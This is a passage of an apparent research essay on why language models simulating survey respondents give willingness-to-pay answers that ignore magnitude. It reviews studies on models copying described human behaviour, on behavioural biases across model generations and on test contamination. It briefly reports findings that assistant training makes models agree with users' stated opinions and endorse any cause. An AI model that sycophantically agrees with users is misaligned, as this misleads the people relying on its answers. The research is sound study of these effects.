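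Testing the short and long descriptions on people would also be useful. If people are also willing to pay twice as much for the same good when its description is longer, a model that does so imitates survey respondents better than it seems to, and some of the scope responses in the human literature may come from larger goods having longer descriptions.

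## Why a model's answers follow magnitude or ignore it

On average, the models in Raiyan's experiment gave no more to eight children than to one. But when a prompt listed 40 wins and losses together, two models' ratings rose almost in proportion to the amount of money. Several explanations could account for such results, and they make different predictions.

Models learn from text that people wrote, so if people give little weight to numbers when they write about good causes, the models may imitate that. A model may also recall something more specific, such as the averages from the bird survey, or the scope test and the result economists hope to see. It may use a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income for any good cause, or do the arithmetic when the prompt gives it two amounts to compare. Its training as an assistant may also push it towards generosity or agreement, whatever the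 amount.

| Explanation | Answers when each amount has its own prompt | Change that should make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Nearly flat | Describing people who behave differently |
| Recall of the experiment | Close to the published figures | New numbers or an unfamiliar good |
| Recall of the scope test | Rising with the amount | Hiding the signs of a valuation survey |
| Fixed share of income | Flat | A different income |
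| Arithmetic on visible amounts | Flat | Showing several amounts together |
| Training as an assistant | High for every amount | Using the base model |

Most of these explanations predict flat answers, so researchers can learn little about the cause from flat answers alone. They learn more by making the changes in the last column.

Existing data count against the simplest rule of thumb, a fixed share of income. That rule would give a household the same price for every programme and make the income elasticity exactly one. In Alexander and Kling's study, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates for a household earning $75,000 were 1.6 per cent of income for the smaller local programme (minimum Level 3) and 2.4 per cent for the larger one (minimum Level 2). Most income elasticities were above one, so the share usually rose with income. A rule with a bigger share for cleaner water and a discount for distance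 would fit better, but a rule of thumb with enough adjustments is hard to distinguish from a valuation.

### Copying what people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) provide the most direct evidence for imitation in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B how people had behaved and measured how far the models' own choices followed that behavior.

The first experiment used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. Half the prompts described people as preferring smaller sums of Tenits to larger sums of Tanas, such as 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and the other half described the reverse. The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a certain sum in one currency. When the certain sum was 10, copying people cost nothing, and in 37.5 per cent of runs the model took the certain sum only if it was in the favoured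 currency. That figure fell to 17 per cent when the certain sum was 5 and copying people meant giving up half the money.

In the second experiment, people had chosen the larger sum, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would do the same. The amounts fully explain these choices, so they don't show which currency people like. The models' answers still followed the currency's name. They favoured the currency people had picked about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred a preference for it in every written answer.

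The wording may have encouraged this mistake. The prompt said that people "tend to treat them differently" before it listed the choices, so even a careful reader might take the list as examples of a preference. Removing that phrase would make the test cleaner.

A third experiment offered models coin-toss bets that would either win $6 or lose a set amount from $2 to $7. The prompt first described an invented study in which people were either cautious (most refused to risk $5) or bold (most would risk $6). Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised each run by λ, the weight on losses relative to equal gains. If a model accepts the bet with a $4 loss but rejects the one with a $5 loss, its λ is between 6/5 and 6/4, and they take the midpoint, 1.35.

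| Behaviour described in the prompt | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 cautious people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 cautious people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 bold people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 bold people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Both models followed the reported behaviour almost regardless of whether the study had 43 participants or 246 times as many. This is also a failure to respond to magnitude, in this case the amount of evidence.

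Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether reading about a bias can produce it in a model. They gave the models the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion, which put people's average λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the review with the highest figure and 1.04 after the one with the lowest, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's λ differed much less between the same two reviews, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read those two papers in full, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08, respectively.

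Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so a model that obeyed had little besides the review's findings to base its answer on. The currency experiments are better evidence of copying because they asked for the model's own preferences.

In all of these experiments, the information about human behaviour came from the prompt. Training text may have the same effect, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not vary it. Their results show that models readily copy behaviour described in the prompt. This makes it more plausible that flat WTP comes from flat human answers in the training text, but does not establish it.

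They also repeated one experiment with GPT-4o deciding on all six bets at once. GPT-4o then followed people's reported behaviour only when the win and the loss were equal, so that accepting and rejecting had the same expected value. When it had decided on one bet at a time, the reported behaviour had mattered most for the $5 loss, where refusing costs 50 cents on average.

This supports the arithmetic explanation and agrees with the steeper ratings that Marks and Vollberg found in joint evaluation. But seeing the amounts can't be the only cause, because the original prompt already listed all six bets. Giving the six answers together seems to have helped too. The rerun needs replicating, because the paper describes it only briefly and calls it a rerun of the second currency experiment, although the bets come from the coin-toss experiment.

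### Larger models, beliefs and preferences

If poor reasoning caused flat answers, they should disappear as models improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that improvement depends on the type of question. They put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample, and six concerned preferences, such as whether to take a gamble. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human departure from rationality) or neither. For preferences, "rational" meant consistent with expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each final outcome by its probability.

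| Change in share of answers (percentage points) | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models compared with older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger models compared with smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

Newer and larger models were better at statistics but less rational in their preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

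Human preferences can depend on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss. Suppose a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000, while a person who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are identical, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this pattern in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B never did.

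In Alexander and Kling's study, the two newest models were the ones with proper demand curves. The results above might suggest instead that better models will respond less to scope, because WTP is a preference. The adviser role may explain the difference, because it makes a preference question more like a problem with a right answer. There were also only six preference questions, and all 12 models are now old.

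Bini and colleagues suspect that the human-like preferences come partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer in comparisons. They did not test this, and the same split could arise if models recall textbooks, which usually give the correct answer to a statistical puzzle but often report what most people choose in a preference puzzle.

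Bini and colleagues had little success correcting the biases by prompting. One sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. They then tried longer prompts on three of the preference questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not improve the answers further. Adding a summary of the research on these biases, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the one-sentence prompt.

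We would expect this if models copy the behaviour they read about. Raiyan's lesson on the identifiable victim effect also failed to remove the effect. Researchers who want coherent WTP may not get it by explaining scope insensitivity in the prompt.

### Training as an assistant

An assistant trained to be helpful and agreeable might endorse any good cause at any price. Claude Haiku 4.5's 600 yes votes fit this explanation, as do the models that always donated $5. But assistant training isn't necessary for flat answers, since the base model that Marks and Vollberg tested also gave nearly flat ratings. Raiyan's comparisons of base and tuned models were inconclusive.

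*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives some indirect support. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and examines the internal components that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. The base model already had these components, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the tuned model. A referendum question doesn't include the user's opinion, so this finding alone can't explain the yes votes. Researchers could test for agreement by adding a sentence in which the household says it is for or against the programme.

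Assistant training also seems to make answers more uniform. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave 59 survey questions about economic issues to three pairs of base and tuned models. When the models answered as individual respondents, the base models matched the human distribution of answers more closely. The tuned models' answers varied much less, and they roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the answers vary less because a tuned model is an assistant character playing a respondent, but they note that the training may simply make the output less random.

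When asked to predict the percentages directly, the tuned models generally did better than the base models. This suggests another way to simulate the bird survey: asking the model what share of Atlanta shoppers would give each amount. Tuning may also help models predict the direction of an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) credits tuning with helping models reproduce the results of laboratory experiments in operations management.

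### How to test for recall

The simplest way to test whether a model recalls published results is to ask it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model reported recalling 14, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.2 of the published Cohen's d. This suggests that exact recall of results is rare. However, a model can learn about an effect without learning its size, and most of the models Raiyan tested could define the identifiable victim effect.

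Altering the question is a better test. A researcher could replace the 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds with 3,100, 47,000 and 460,000, or ask about newts that drown in roadside drains. If the model's answers resemble the shoppers' answers only when the question uses the original birds and numbers, the model is probably recalling the survey. Withholding names, as Alexander and Kling did with their water-quality scale, removes another cue.

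Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) ran this kind of test for the expanded version of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They asked GPT-4 to judge how fair it was to raise the price of a $15 snow shovel after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and used new stories, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday. They also used stories that GPT-4 wrote to produce different answers.

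Left-leaning personas generally still judged the increases less fair than right-leaning ones did. In every version, each extra dollar lowered the fairness rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on a four-point scale. A new price of $100 instead of $16 therefore lowered it by about 0.3 to 0.8 points.

This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model that has learned the general principle can apply it to bread as easily as to shovels. Horton and colleagues see no harm in that, and compare the model to a student who has memorised not just the answer to one game but the definition of an equilibrium, and can use it in unfamiliar games.

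This is a good defence if the aim is to predict people. But in a test of coherence, recalling the principle is the problem, because a model that has learned that larger programmes should cost more can apply that rule to a question about newts too. An adding-up test is harder to pass by applying the rule, since a model can't work out from "more is worth more" what a second clean lake is worth once the first is clean.

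Surveys carried out after the model's training data end provide the strongest evidence. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain that if a model was trained on the studies used to check it, its accuracy on them will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Few researchers guard against this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which tested predictions on new scenarios. If a survey on an unfamiliar good were completed after the cut-off and run on the model before the results were published, the model could not be recalling the human results, though it could still be recalling the principle that people should pay more for a larger amount of a good.

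Training on a study doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it, either. Horton and colleagues gave four models well-known money-sharing games that were almost certainly in their training data. Without personas, the models chose quite differently from people.

### What simulations can say about warm glow

Simulations seem to offer a quick refutation of Kahneman and Knetsch's warm-glow account:

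1. If the warm-glow account is right, people's answers are flat because they buy moral satisfaction.
2. A model that answers a survey makes no payment and need not get any satisfaction.
3. Some models' answers are flat all the same.
4. So moral satisfaction does not explain flat answers.

The second premise is safe because it requires only that a model can produce "$25" without feelings, not that models have none. The sympathy ratings that Raiyan collected can't settle whether a model has feelings, because the ratings are text produced by the same process as the dollar amounts. The third premise is true of some models, such as Qwen3-235B, whose donations did not vary with the number of hungry children.

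But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can learn people's answers without sharing their motive. Suppose shoppers do pay $25 for the satisfaction of helping, whatever the number of birds. A model trained on their answers can learn simply that $25 is a normal reply. A spreadsheet that stores the same answers would also return $25 for any number of birds, and nobody would treat its output as evidence of why the shoppers chose that amount.

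Bayes' rule shows the problem more exactly. Let F be the finding that a model's answers are flat:

odds after F = odds before F × P(F if warm glow is right) / P(F if a rival is right).

Warm glow and its rivals are all explanations of the same flat human answers. If the model copies those answers, F is equally likely whichever explanation is right. If that probability is 0.8, for example, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so observing F doesn't change the odds between the explanations.

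A model that had never learned from people's charitable giving would avoid this problem. Flat answers from it would show that flatness can arise without moral satisfaction, but not that it does so in people. The experiment with orange juice and pens already showed that embedding can occur without charity.

A model's passing a scope test doesn't support the warm-glow account either. The absence of warm glow is only one difference that could explain why the model responds to quantity more than people do. The model also has no household budget, no doubts about whether the programme will work and no reason to hurry through the survey, and it may be recalling the scope test.

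Writing a motive into a persona doesn't help explain why a model's answers ignore magnitude. If a prompt says that the respondent enjoys giving and doesn't care how many birds are saved, giving the same answer for different numbers of birds shows only that the model followed the prompt. In Horton and colleagues' sharing games, models told to care only about fairness, total payoff or their own payoff nearly always chose accordingly.

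### Simulations as a source of hypotheses

The best defense of simulation is that it can suggest what to test on people. Horton proposed this kind of piloting, though Horton and colleagues have a financial interest in the company behind their simulation software.

Suppose a survey tells some respondents that if they decline to pay for the pond covers, a foundation will pay instead. People who care only about the birds should offer little or nothing, while people who want the satisfaction of giving might offer nearly as much as before. A researcher could try 50 versions of the survey on a model in an afternoon. The answers might reveal that the foundation's role is confusing, or suggest that its offer matters more when there are few birds. Either finding would be useful before paying for a human sample, regardless of why the model answered as it did.

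This use is sound as long as the simulation only helps to choose the experiment and people's answers decide the result. It is safer if the simulated respondents have already predicted people's behaviour in a related setting. Horton and colleagues mixed fair, efficient and selfish personas to match people's choices in simple sharing games, then tested the mixture on more complicated games. Its mean squared error was about half that of models without personas.

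False positives are the main risk. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but also found significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none. If 10 out of 100 hypotheses about warm glow were true, a simulation with those rates would support about 8 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones. Only about 10 per cent of the supported hypotheses would then be true, the same share as in the original 100.

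Those are the highest rates reported for any model, and some models may be better at screening ideas. To find out, researchers could report every design they simulated and also test a few designs on people that the simulation did not support. If these designs succeed as often as the ones it supported, the simulation isn't helping researchers choose.
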